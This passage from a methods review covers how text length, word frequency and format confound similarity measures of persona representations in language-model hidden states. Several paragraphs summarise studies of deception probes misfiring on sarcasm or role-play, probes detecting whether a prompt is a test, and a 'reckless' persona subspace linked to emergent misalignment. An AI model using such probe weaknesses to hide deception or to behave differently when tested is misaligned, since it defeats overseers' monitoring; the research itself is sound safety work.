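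Correlated noise cancels less. If $c(\tau)$ is the correlation between tokens $\tau$ positions apart, then $n$ tokens average out like a smaller number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+2\sum_{\tau=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{\tau}{n}\right)c(\tau)}$$

Suppose any two tokens in a text have a correlation of just 0.05, however far apart they are. Then 30 tokens count as only about 12 independent tokens, 100 count as about 17, and 1,000 count as just under 20. With $r=40.96$, going from 30 to 100 tokens raises the expected cosine from 0.23 to 0.29, whereas under the original formula it would rise from 0.42 to 0.71. Because the correlation decays more slowly in deeper layers, a length correction fitted at one layer may be wrong at another.

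The part that does not cancel is the part a persona study wants. Split each token's departure from $\mu$ into a text component $t$, which is the same throughout the text and reflects its topic, style and persona, and token noise, which is not. Let $a=\|t\|^2/S$, and let $r$ now count the token noise only. For two texts of length $n$,

$$\cos_{\text{unrelated}}\approx\frac{1}{1+a+r/n}\qquad\qquad\cos_{\text{same component}}\approx\frac{1+a}{1+a+r/n}$$

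Length enters only through $r/n$, so its importance in a persona comparison depends on how large $r/n$ is relative to $a$. Both have the shared energy $S$ in the denominator, so a strong shared direction shrinks the persona signal and the length effect together. A high random-pair cosine therefore doesn't show which of the two is larger.

### Length and similarity in code models

Most evidence that length matters in real decoders comes from programming languages, where solutions to the same task can differ greatly in length. Earlier studies had used cosine similarity to argue that code models represent other languages by way of Python. Mitra and Kumar took 164 problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, and measured how much closer Python was to the other languages than those languages were to one another. They then tested how well the ratio of the shorter token count to the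 longer one predicted this "Python proximity".

| Model | Variance explained by length ratio alone |
|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 72% |
| CodeLlama 7B, Python version | 75% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 52% |

Adding syntax-tree depth and the share of tokens the programs had in common improved the prediction by at most about one percentage point. Length had a weaker effect in ordinary language. For translated sentence pairs in Mistral 7B, the length ratio explained 23% of the variance in cosine similarity between English and French, and 33% between English and German.

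A regression like this cannot show that averaging is the cause. A Python solution that is much shorter than the Java one may solve the problem in a different way, for example by calling a built-in function, and then the content differs along with the length. Mitra and Kumar's own explanation also runs against their formula. They argue that Python looks close to other languages because its solutions are short, but in the formula a shorter text has a lower cosine with everything. The regression agrees with the formula here, since Python looked closest on problems where the lengths were similar. If averaging is responsible, Python's brevity makes it look less central than it is. (Their remedy is to replace cosine with CKA, which depended far less on length.)

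Diera and colleagues found still stronger correlations with length. Before they controlled for it, pairs of programming languages whose programs differed more in length had lower similarity, with rank correlations of magnitude 0.24 to 0.49 across nearly all layers of their three models. How close each language came to English descriptions of the problems also correlated with its average program length, peaking at 0.88 in CodeLlama and 0.96 in Qwen2.5-Coder. These peaks were at layer 17 of 33 and layer 23 of 29, roughly the layers persona researchers tend to study. Each of these correlations is based on only eleven languages.

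StarEncoder, the most anisotropic of the three models, showed no significant correlation between length and closeness to English at any layer. This seems inconsistent with a length effect that grows with anisotropy, although StarEncoder's correlations between programming languages were about as large as those of the other two models.

None of these figures gives the size of the effect. With $r=0.1$, length moves the cosine only between 0.997 and 0.999, but it would explain all of the variance if nothing else varied. A persona study needs to measure how much length changes its own score and compare that with the difference between personas.

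### A published trend that was mostly length

*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) provides that comparison for an earlier study of Liu's. The earlier study compared two political forums on Reddit and found that after December 2022, around the arrival of ChatGPT, comments by conservative users became more alike than their previous trend predicted, while comments by liberal users changed far less. It measured similarity as the average cosine between comments, using mean-pooled vectors from DeBERTa-v3, a text encoder that turns text into vectors and does not write replies.

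Over the same period, the conservative users' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped shrinking. If shorter comments score as less alike, the similarity score should fall until 2022 and then level off. Someone who expects the fall to continue will mistake the levelling off for a rise.

Liu and Shu first took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut each one to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, so authors and topics were identical at every length. The average cosine rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, an increase eight times the size of the reported break.

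The formula with a text component can reproduce these two scores, with $r\approx0.78$ per word and $a\approx0.028$. Without the text component, a formula fitted to the 10-word score would predict 0.993 at 150 words, well above what Liu and Shu observed. With it, unrelated comments level off at 0.973 however long they get. Naturally long comments, of more than 120 words each, averaged 0.970. Two parameters fitted to two numbers are only an illustration, but it is a useful one:

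| | 10 words each | 150 words each |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated comments (observed) | 0.904 | 0.968 |
| Comments with the same text component (implied) | 0.929 | 0.995 |

Two short comments that differ only in token noise would get a lower similarity score than two long comments with nothing in common. On these figures, token noise outweighs the text component in any comment shorter than about 28 words.

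Liu and Shu ran a length placebo to find out how much of the published effect came from length. They swapped every comment for a random one of similar length, drawn from all groups and months, and repeated the analysis fifty times. This kept each month's mix of lengths but removed any connection to politics, topic or date. The conservative forum's score rose relative to the liberal one by 0.0089 in the real data and by 0.0072, or 81% as much, in the placebo data. The result was statistically significant in 58% of the placebo runs.

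Short comments might still differ from long ones in topic, and the placebo's result would include that difference. Liu and Shu therefore ran a simulation with fixed content. For every group and month, they drew comments from the same pool of 8,000 long comments and cut them to the lengths the group had written that month. Any difference between groups could then come only from length, and it amounted to 78% of the observed effect. In a simpler version, one group's comments shrank by 30% over two years and then stayed the same length, while the other group's length never changed. The standard analysis found a significant rise in December 2022 in 55% of runs, although nothing had happened then.

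Their preferred correction compares comments of similar length. They sorted comments into five bands, with limits at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words, computed the average cosine within each band, and weighted the five averages equally. The effect fell from 3.96 standard deviations of the monthly series to 1.09, which was no longer distinguishable from zero (p = 0.26).

On two technical sites in Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, answers by contrast grew longer after ChatGPT's release, from an average of 103 to 109 words on one and from 95 to 110 on the other. Their similarity jumped by about 1.6 standard deviations on each site, but the placebo jumped by 1.9 and 2.1, so length more than accounted for the change.

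Some findings survive controlling for length. Within length bands, the squared distance between the average left-wing and the average right-wing comment on the conservative forum fell from 0.0145 in 2019 to 0.0018 in 2022. A placebo that preserved each camp's comment lengths never produced a distance above 0.001. This comparison is similar in form to one between two personas, and it gives an example of a result well above what length alone produces.

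### From text encoders to chat models

The sizes of these effects will not carry over to chat models, and even the direction may not. Liu and Shu repeated the truncation test with two encoders trained to judge whether sentences are similar. On Reddit comments, similarity rose with length in BGE, from 0.452 to 0.612, and stayed nearly flat in mpnet. On Stack Exchange answers, similarity stayed nearly flat in BGE and fell with length in mpnet up to about 40 words. Like DeBERTa, chat models are not trained to produce comparable vectors for whole texts, so the flat mpnet result on Reddit comments is weak evidence that length won't affect similarity in chat models.

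The tests still work for chat models, and truncation is cleaner there. DeBERTa's attention is bidirectional, so cutting a comment changes the vector of every remaining word. In a chat model, the hidden states of the first 50 tokens are the same whether or not the text continues, so a researcher who has saved the hidden states for the full text can compute the whole curve by averaging over shorter prefixes.

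Text length can affect similarity even when the vector comes from the last token alone, with no averaging. Mitra and Kumar tested CLIP, an image-text model that takes its text vector from the last token. Length explained 21% of the variance in cosine similarity when they used that vector, and under 1% when they averaged the token vectors instead.

Length affects other scores differently. The projection of a mean-pooled vector is the average of its tokens' projections, so under the simple model length affects its spread but not its expected value. If the noise is independent across tokens, the standard deviation is four times as large for 25-token replies as for 400-token replies. An alarm set to trigger when the projection onto an assistant direction drops below a fixed threshold would then go off more often for short replies, even if the persona never changed.

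The Euclidean distance between two texts' averaged hidden states shrinks as the texts get longer. If the texts differ only in token noise, it falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens in each. This bears on a result in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026). They gave models personas of increasing detail, averaged the final-layer hidden states of the replies over a fixed set of questions, and measured the mean distance between personas. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the distance fell from 14.38 for personas with only an age and a gender to 5.90 when they added education, decision style and background. They call this persona manifold collapse and conclude that richer descriptions make a model's personas more alike.

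Longer replies would also reduce the distance. To produce the entire fall through independent noise alone, replies would have to become about six times as long, which seems a lot for three extra attributes, but doubling their length would cut the distance by up to 29%. Bhattacharyya and colleagues described the same personas in anything from 12 to 2,050 tokens and found no steady trend, which rules out description length as the main cause. However, the pooled vectors come from the replies, so reply length still needs to be checked.

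### A procedure for persona data

The relevant text length is the number of tokens that enter each average, excluding the template and any giant vectors. The median and range of this number for each persona show whether length is a problem. If one persona's longest reply is shorter than another's shortest, no adjustment can separate persona from length without assumptions about texts that neither persona produced.

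A truncation curve shows how cosine similarity changes with text length. It can be drawn by taking replies of at least 200 tokens, averaging only the first 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 hidden states, and plotting the cosine for unrelated pairs at each length. Plotting pairs from the same persona alongside shows whether the gap between personas is larger than the rise due to length. The curve applies only to the layer, model and pooling rule used.

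The opening of a reply may differ in kind from the rest, and later tokens have more context before them. Lubana and colleagues found that the number of dimensions hidden states occupy grows steadily with position in the text. A second curve, drawn from tokens picked at random across the whole reply, is therefore useful. If the two curves disagree, position matters as well as the number of tokens.

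A **placebo test** estimates the range of scores that length alone can produce. Each reply is swapped for a random reply of nearly the same length, and everything is recomputed, including the persona direction if there is one. This is repeated a few dozen times. The replacements should come from many personas. If only the pirate persona writes replies under 20 tokens, all the short replacements will also come from that persona, and a difference caused by persona will be wrongly attributed to length.

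Liu and Shu's simulation avoids this problem. The researcher generates one pool of long replies without any persona, cuts them to the lengths that each persona produced, and runs the analysis on the result. Any apparent difference between personas is then due to length. In a chat model, this needs only one pass over the pool.

The simplest way to match replies on length is to pool the same number of tokens from each. Researchers can also compare replies within length bands, as Liu and Shu did, or keep only pairs of similar length. Ji and colleagues, for example, kept pairs in which the reply with a persona was between 0.8 and 1.2 times as long as the one without.

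Matching texts by length discards data and can make the remaining sample less typical. Diera and colleagues kept only programs of 200 to 800 characters, which cut the spread in average length between languages from 6.1-fold to 1.61-fold. This kept 75% of the C++ programs but only 23% of the Rust ones. The average length rose from 279 to 384 characters for Python and fell from 1,705 to 596 for Rust. Matching replies by length can likewise leave a sample that is untypical of each persona.

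**Regression adjustment**, or residualising, predicts the score from length and analyses the residuals. It keeps all the data, but it depends on getting the shape of the relation right, and a straight line is usually wrong. For example, suppose a feature equals $1-10/n$ for a reply of $n$ tokens, whatever the persona. It rises by an average of 0.0125 per token across terse replies of 20 to 40 tokens, but by only 0.000125 per token across wordy replies of 200 to 400 tokens. No single line fits both groups, and the misfit will look like an effect of persona.

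*Persona Intensity Produces a Dose-Response Shift in KV-Cache Spectral Shape* shows that a result can depend on how length is corrected for. The study gave three small chat models system prompts with five levels of persona, from a neutral baseline to a full character voice. It measured the key-value cache, the vectors that attention stores for earlier tokens, rather than hidden states. After a linear correction for length, 9 of 16 comparisons between levels were still significant, some with very large effects. With a separate slope for each group, every comparison fell to about chance, with AUROC below 0.55.

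One effect survived in a later analysis. The cache's variation tended to be spread more unevenly across its directions as persona intensity rose, with a rank correlation of 0.67. The study separates this change in shape from changes in size, which it attributes to verbosity.

Separate slopes can also remove too much. When persona largely determines length, the regression can hardly separate their effects, and a persona may also change how the internal geometry develops over a reply. Fitting the length curve on neutral replies, with $1/n$ as the predictor, avoids using the persona data to estimate the correction. Controlling for length barely changes some persona effects. Ji and colleagues found that a persona multiplied the odds of obeying an explicit constraint, such as a ban on commas, by 0.124 before adjustment for length and by 0.127 after it.

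**Padding can distort the comparison.** Adding filler to the shorter text equalises the token counts, but the filler has hidden states of its own. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) measured how many directions a model's hidden states spread over when it lies and when it answers honestly. The prompts that asked for lies were longer, so Nyoma padded the honest ones with repeated "Note:" tokens. The padding alone raised the honest score from 0.160 to 0.179, closing about a quarter of the gap to the lies' score of 0.238. The lie still scored higher in all 20 pairs.

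Repeated tokens probably have similar hidden states, so they should add fewer new directions than the same number of ordinary words. If so, padding with a repeated word is too weak a control for length when measuring spread. When measuring cosine similarity, averaging over the padding pulls all the padded texts towards the same vector and makes them look alike. Varied, neutral text is better padding, and it should stay out of the average, but leaving it out makes the number of pooled tokens as unequal as before. Cutting the longer text equalizes that number without adding anything to the model's context.

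## Controlling for token frequency, vocabulary and format

Two replies of equal length can still differ in vocabulary and format. A pirate character uses rare words such as "avast", a bureaucrat writes "pursuant to", and the default assistant often uses common words and bulleted lists. Word rarity alone can change a cosine similarity, at least in older models, and format can change a score even more.

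### Common words score as less alike

In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) compared cosine similarity with human judgement for common and rare words. They used 5,423 pairs of sentences that share a target word, with expert labels for whether the word means the same thing in both. For each sentence, they averaged the word's hidden states over BERT's last four layers, then took the cosine between the two sentences' vectors.

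The cosine similarity between a word's BERT embeddings in two sentences fell as the word became more frequent in BERT's training data. Frequency alone explained 13% of the variance in cosine among pairs with the same meaning and 14% among pairs with different meanings. The effect remained after controlling for the number of dictionary senses, the part of speech and whether the word had the same form in both sentences. In the tenth of pairs with the most frequent words, experts judged that 54% had the same meaning, while a cosine threshold of 0.8, tuned on separate pairs, classified only 25% that way.

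Zhou and colleagues also used a second dataset, which had human similarity ratings from 1 to 10. Higher frequency still went with lower cosine similarity after they included the ratings in the regression. But a linear correction for frequency hardly helped predict the ratings, raising the variance explained by cosine and the other predictors from 44.3% to 44.6%.

Their explanation is that a frequent word's hidden states spread over a larger region. For each of 39,621 words, they took the hidden states of ten occurrences and found the smallest ball that contained them. The ball's radius correlated with the logarithm of the word's frequency (correlation 0.62).

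They show in two dimensions how a larger ball could lower similarity. Let a word's occurrences fill a ball with centre $x_c$ and radius $r$, and let $w$ be the vector of another word, pointing along a line from the origin that just touches the ball. Seen from the origin, the ball covers an angle of

$$2\arcsin\frac{r}{\|x_c\|}$$

measured from the direction of $w$. A cosine threshold of 0.8 accepts only occurrences within 37° of $w$. If $r$ is half of $\|x_c\|$, the ball covers 60°, and about 61% of that arc passes the threshold. If $r$ is 0.7 of $\|x_c\|$, the ball covers 89°, and only 41% passes. The argument requires the ball to keep touching the same line as it grows. It also doesn't explain why a common word has a lower cosine with itself in another sentence, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge.

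Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala (2023), in *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by ℓ2 Norm Discounting*, blame the norm instead. They found that the norm of a word's average vector rises with its log-frequency, with a correlation of 0.38 for ordinary words and 0.17 for function words such as "the". They therefore discount each norm by a factor $\alpha$:

$$\cos_\alpha(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\alpha_x\,\|y\|\,\alpha_y},\qquad \alpha=1+m\,(b-\log\psi)$$

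Here $\psi$ is the word's count in a reference corpus, and $m$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the meaning labels. The discount roughly halved the drop in similarity as word frequency increased. On separate examples, it raised recall of same-meaning pairs from 0.75 to 0.84 but lowered precision from 0.64 to 0.61.

The proposed cause is doubtful, because cosine already divides by the norms. A larger norm lowers the cosine only if the dot product doesn't grow in proportion, which means the angle has widened. In practice, the discount raises the scores of frequent words. With the fitted constants, an ordinary word with a log-frequency of 15 has $\alpha\approx0.957$, which multiplies the cosine between two of its occurrences by 1.09. A vector compared with itself would then score 1.09, above the maximum cosine of 1.

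### Thin evidence for chat models

Both studies tested only BERT, a 2018 masked model trained to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. Chat models process each token using only the text before it, and there is little direct evidence on whether frequency distorts their similarity scores in the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which reviews frequency effects in language models, still relies on BERT for its evidence about similarity.

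Newer studies do show that decoder vectors contain a large component related to common words. In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) reduced a passage about interpretability to one final-layer vector and checked which tokens it made most likely. For Llama 3.1 8B, the top three were "the", a comma and "a". They then removed the half of the vector's directions most involved in producing frequent tokens. With one common extraction prompt, agreement with human ratings of sentence similarity rose from 63.0 to 69.5 (out of 100) in a small Qwen model, from 64.2 to 66.6 in Mistral 7B and from 75.2 to 76.7 in Llama.

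This fits the earlier finding by Macocco and colleagues that extreme dimensions in the last layer promote common words. Early layers may have a similar component, because *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the tokens best matching the hidden states in those layers are mostly frequent.

These results concern the words a vector predicts, whereas Zhou and colleagues varied the words the model was reading. Bernas and colleagues measured frequency and spread in decoders and found that the input vectors of frequent tokens moved less between training checkpoints, with a correlation of about −0.5. This does not contradict the larger spread of frequent words across sentences in BERT, because it measures variation over training. None of these studies tests whether frequent words get lower cosines in a current chat model when meaning is held constant.

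Researchers can check for a frequency confound in their own model by computing the average log-frequency of the tokens in replies written without a persona, then testing whether it predicts how similar the replies' hidden states are. The frequencies should come from the same kind of text as the replies. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) found that the tokens that dominated Pythia's predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with token frequencies in the dataset the model was given, but only 0.25 with frequencies in a collection of books.

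### How wording and format enter the score

Mean pooling makes vocabulary part of the vector directly. Let $p_w$ be the share of a reply's tokens that are token $w$, and $\bar h_w$ the average hidden state at those tokens. The pooled vector is $\sum_w p_w\bar h_w$, and for tokens that both replies use, the difference between personas $A$ and $B$ splits exactly into two parts:

$$\sum_w (p_w^A-p_w^B)\,\frac{\bar h_w^A+\bar h_w^B}{2}\;+\;\sum_w \frac{p_w^A+p_w^B}{2}\,(\bar h_w^A-\bar h_w^B)$$

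The first sum comes from the personas using tokens at different rates, and the second from their having different hidden states at the same tokens. If line breaks and list markers make up 20% of the assistant's tokens and 2% of the pirate's, they add to the first sum regardless of either persona's character. The second sum is closer to what a persona study is meant to measure, although the surrounding words still affect it. Tokens that only one persona uses, as when one answers in French, count entirely as a vocabulary difference.

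Persona prompts change many surface features of the text together. *Does Persona Make LLMs K-pop Fans?* (2026) simulated a concert audience with ten agents. Giving the agents personas made them differ in message length and in how often they used capitals and emoji, all of which were similar without personas. *Back in Style* (2026) found that models given only a general character type often left out acronyms and sometimes used capitals in the opposite way to the specification. Spelling out the style corrected this in several models. The wording of a persona prompt can therefore change these features even when the intended character is the same.

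Some methods build differences in wording into the persona direction. For a "humorous" direction, *Steering at the Source* (2026) includes a prompt for "jokes, puns, and playful language" and a neutral counterpart telling the model to avoid jokes and puns. Subtracting the average activations gives a direction that contains the vocabulary of jokes as well as any humorous character.

The words a question calls for can also overlap with a persona's vocabulary. *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) used marker words to detect two personas, a deadpan nurse and an anxious programmer. The nurse's list included "starter", and the question was about a sourdough starter, so any sensible answer looked somewhat like the nurse's. The paper bases its claims about persona on the programmer's markers, which did not overlap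 with the question.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, shows that a measurement can depend almost entirely on format. Earlier work had trained probes, simple classifiers that read hidden states, to tell whether a prompt came from a test of the model or from ordinary use. Test prompts are often multiple-choice questions, while ordinary prompts are conversational. Devbunova trained such a probe on Llama 3.1 8B with prompt lengths matched, then rewrote ordinary user requests in test format. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone, without the test format, had almost no effect.

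Devbunova then trained a second probe on all four combinations of purpose and format. It misclassified only 7.2% of the reformatted requests and recognised every conversational test prompt, whereas the first probe had recognised none. But the ordinary requests in both formats came from one collection of chats and the test prompts came from other datasets, so the second probe may partly have learned to recognise the sources.

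A persona study can cross persona with format in the same way, by collecting both pirate and assistant replies as lists and as prose, all with the same chat template. For documents, the equivalent control has the same layout and an unrelated subject.

### Predicting the result from the text alone

A text-only baseline predicts the same label or distance without using the model's activations. The simplest is a bag of words, which counts words and ignores their order. A common version, TF-IDF, gives less weight to words that appear in many texts. An n-gram baseline also counts short sequences of words or characters. A sentence-encoder baseline uses vectors from a separate model trained to represent meaning.

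How much a hidden-state probe outperforms a text-only baseline varies greatly. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), TF-IDF identified sycophantic replies with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.97 for Gemma 3 12B, only 0.01 to 0.03 below the activation probe. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 0.03 to 0.08. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and jailbreaks from word patterns alone. Hidden states added more in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), where the task was to sort questions into six levels of difficulty. The probe was 90% accurate, compared with 73% for TF-IDF and 62% for sentence embeddings.

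If a TF-IDF classifier is as accurate as a probe, the hidden states are unnecessary for that test, though the probe may still use something other than words. If the probe is more accurate, it may have picked up grammar or word order that TF-IDF misses, which need not reflect persona. Both must be trained on the same examples, or the comparison will partly reflect how much data each had.

Distances between personas need a baseline that predicts distances. For replies $i$ and $j$, a simple regression is

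$$d_{\text{hidden}}(i,j)=\beta_0+\beta_1 d_{\text{words}}(i,j)+\beta_2 d_{\text{encoder}}(i,j)+\beta_3\,\text{same}(i,j)+\varepsilon$$

where "same" is 1 if both replies come from one persona and 0 otherwise. A negative $\beta_3$ means that replies from one persona are closer than their wording predicts. Twenty replies give 190 pairs but only twenty independent texts, so an ordinary significance test would be far too confident. Shuffling the persona labels across whole replies gives a fairer test. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) uses a related regression for 5,000 nouns, and found that a model's behaviour in a word task helped predict its hidden-state similarities beyond what lexical baselines and other models' similarities could.

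### Tests with misleading cues

Ordinary test data cannot distinguish a concept from its usual vocabulary if the two always occur together. A harder test uses texts whose surface features suggest the wrong answer.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden state at the last prompt token to detect whether a user's request requires outside information, further processing, or an action that changes something. They then tested the probes on 220 requests with misleading wording. In one, the user says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests that the model needs to look up live inventory, but the request already contains the answer.

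| Requirement tested | Bag of words | N-grams | Sentence encoder | Llama 3.1 8B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside information | 61.0% | 64.9% | 55.8% | 72.7% |
| Further processing | 44.3% | 44.3% | 55.7% | 67.1% |
| Changing something | 79.5% | 76.7% | 75.3% | 97.3% |
| All three correct | 38.6% | 35.9% | 37.3% | 60.5% |

The probe beat the bag of words by 12 to 23 percentage points on the individual requirements. Its advantage over the best text-only baseline for each requirement was 8 to 18 points, and the smallest gap, 8 points, was six requests out of 77. The probe got all three requirements right for 94% of ordinary requests, but misleading wording lowered its accuracy too. The hidden states therefore contain information that these baselines miss, but the probe still depends partly on surface cues. Choo and colleagues did not test personas, so the size of the advantage may be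 different for them.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two published deception probes for Llama 3.3 70B in a way that is closer to persona work. They wrote prompts that led the model to say false things without trying to deceive anyone, for example by being sarcastic or reciting an actor's line. The probes wrongly flagged 87% to 100% of the sarcastic and recited replies. When the model played an alien who knew little about Earth, they flagged fewer than 36% of replies. When it played a medieval peasant, one probe flagged 96% and the other 4%.

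A comparable test set for a pirate persona would include a historian explaining what "avast" means and a pirate filling in a tax form in plain English. A measure of persona should score the pirate's text as more pirate-like, while a vocabulary detector would give the historian's text the higher score.

### Holding the wording fixed

**Swapping the persona within a template** changes only the character's name in the prompt, so the question and format stay the same. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) did this with 16 identities and a neutral baseline, and measured the probability of the correct answer as the next token. Reading the hidden state at a later token that all the prompts share also avoids comparing the names directly.

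Similarity between hidden states cannot by itself separate a persona from the words that name it. "Pirate" and "sailor" may give similar vectors because the words are related, even if the model plays the two characters differently. A study of demographic identities addresses this with a partial correlation that controls for word similarity. The names can also differ in frequency and token count. Even if the rest of the prompt is fixed, the wording can vary once the model starts writing a reply.

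Using several phrasings for each persona helps if the probe is tested on phrasings it has not seen. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that with only one pair of prompts, a probe may just learn to tell two strings apart. The study used five wordings of honest and deceptive instructions, four with obvious opposites such as "truth" and "falsehood" and a fifth without them. At layer 16, probes trained on the first four scored only 0.45 to 0.69 on the fifth, where 1 is perfect. A probe trained on the fifth scored at least 0.93 on three of the others but 0.32 on the remaining one. An average over all five would have hidden these failures.

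**Feeding the model identical replies** removes differences in the reply as well. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, first had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct answer each question under a neutral prompt. The model then read that answer twice, once after a prompt describing a writer who gives reckless and harmful guidance, and once after a prompt describing a cautious and helpful one. Nadaf checked that the answer's tokens were identical, averaged the hidden states over them, and subtracted:

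$$\delta_\ell=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(h_\ell^{\text{reckless}}[t]-h_\ell^{\text{cautious}}[t]\right)$$

When a model reads the same answer after two different prompts, the answer's length, vocabulary and format are the same in both readings. Subtracting one average hidden state from the other also cancels each token's input vector exactly, because that vector enters the residual stream unchanged both times. The remaining difference is the effect of the earlier prompt, carried forward by attention. This difference is more informative than the cosine between the two averages, which will usually be close to 1 because the answer is the same.

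Nadaf repeated this in medicine, finance, sports and code, and measured how much the main directions of difference overlapped across fields. The overlap was 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random directions. Random directions are a weak baseline, though, and the directions for prompts that changed only the writing style overlapped more, at 0.80. A better test of whether the persona was just a style is how much of its shared directions lay within those for style. The figure was 18% for style and 10% for topic.

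The prompts still differ in this design, so the hidden states may reflect the word "reckless" earlier in the context even if the model hasn't adopted a reckless character. A useful control is a prompt that mentions a reckless writer but gives the model a different role. Nadaf also notes that the difference in hidden states doesn't show how the model would behave.

The reply may also suit one persona better than the other. G. and Lindsey had Llama 3.1 70B write under one persona and read the text under another, and its predictions were less certain than when the personas matched. A sensible answer probably fits a cautious writer better than a reckless one, so part of $\delta$ could come from this mismatch.

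Crossing the prompts with the replies can separate the two effects. Let $h_{PA}$ be the average when the model reads an assistant's reply under a pirate prompt, and define the other three combinations likewise. Then

$$\text{prompt effect}=\tfrac12\big[(h_{PP}-h_{AP})+(h_{PA}-h_{AA})\big]$$

$$\text{match effect}=\tfrac12\big[(h_{PP}-h_{AP})-(h_{PA}-h_{AA})\big]$$

If a mismatch changes the hidden states by the same amount in both directions, it cancels from the prompt effect.

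Training a probe on matched wording does not make it reliable on other text. One of the two deception probes that Gupta and colleagues tested was trained on identical statements read under honest and dishonest instructions, and it still misfired on sarcasm. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) used the same method to train 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the statements, the layer and the tokens they averaged. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the layer only 2.7%. They conclude that the probes capture the kind of deceptive intent the instructions describe, but the result also means that the performance of a persona direction built from one pair of prompts may depend heavily on how those prompts are phrased.

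## Centring, standardising and whitening: what each removes and what each can break

Even when replies are matched on length, wording and format, their hidden states still share a direction and often have a few dimensions with outsized variance. Geometric corrections address both by transforming the vectors after extraction. They take little computation, but each one assumes that some part of the vector is unrelated to persona. When that assumption is wrong, a correction can hide a real difference or create a false one.

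### Subtracting a mean

Centring subtracts the mean of $M$ reference texts from every vector:

$$x'=x-\mu_{\text{ref}},\qquad \mu_{\text{ref}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}x_i$$

Centring is meant to remove the direction that activations share, and it usually does. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied models that produce both text and images. In one of them, UniAR, the average cosine was 0.75 between random text activations, 0.74 between random image activations, and 0.65 between a text activation and an image activation. They scaled every activation to norm 1 and subtracted the midpoint between the text mean and the image mean. The average cosine then fell to 0.17 for text pairs, 0.16 for image pairs and −0.17 for mixed pairs.

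The negative value comes from centring and does not mean that text and images have opposite content. Subtracting the midpoint places the two group means at equal distances on opposite sides of zero, so the average cosine between groups must be about as far below zero as the averages within groups are above it. Centring also pushes the cosines between personas below zero. If $k$ persona vectors have equal norms after centring on their own mean, their cosines average $-1/(k-1)$, which is −1 for two personas and −0.25 for five. In a set of five, a cosine of −0.25 between a pirate and a tax adviser is therefore the value to expect if the personas are unrelated. Lu and colleagues centre on the mean of between 377 and 463 role vectors, so this effect is negligible in their work.

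### Why length survives centring

In the length model used earlier, a text of $n$ tokens has the pooled vector $\mu+t+\bar e$: the shared part, the text's content (including its persona) and leftover token noise with squared norm $N/n$. Centring removes only $\mu$. For two texts of $m$ and $n$ tokens with the same content, the dot product is about $\|t\|^2$, so

$$\cos\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+q/m)(1+q/n)}},\qquad q=\frac{N}{\|t\|^2}$$

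This is Mitra and Kumar's length formula again, with the content part in place of the shared part. The content part is usually much smaller, so $q$ is much larger than the original $r$. The values fitted earlier to Liu and Shu's Reddit comments, $r\approx0.78$ per word and a content part with 0.028 times the squared length of the shared part, give $q\approx28$:

| Pair of comments | 10 words each | 150 words each |
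|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, raw | 0.904 | 0.968 |
| Same content, raw | 0.929 | 0.995 |
| Unrelated, centred | 0 | 0 |
| Same content, centred | 0.26 | 0.84 |

Centring makes the two kinds of pair much easier to tell apart for both short and long comments. But the gap between them is nearly the same at both lengths in the raw scores (0.025 for short comments and 0.027 for long ones), and after centring it is three times as large for long comments as for short ones, so a terse persona would look far less consistent than a wordy one even if both were perfectly stable.

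The zeros in the table depend on the shared part being the same at every length, and in real encoders it isn't. When Liu and Shu centred the DeBERTa vectors of their truncated comments, the average similarity was 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150. Very short and very long comments each occupy their own region, so subtracting one global mean leaves texts of the same length with a shared offset, which raises their similarity. The median comment length in the corpus was between 28 and 47 words, so it makes sense that the global mean suited 40-word comments best.

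This leftover offset affected their main result. Centring increased the apparent rise in similarity on the conservative forum from 3.96 to 8.87 standard deviations, although the larger estimate was imprecise (p = 0.06). Adding three length bands to the centred measure still left a rise of 3.05, compared with 1.09 for five bands without centring. A better reference for a 40-token text is the mean of reference texts cut to 40 tokens. That should remove the offset, but the dependence on $q$ remains.

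### How centring reversed a real effect

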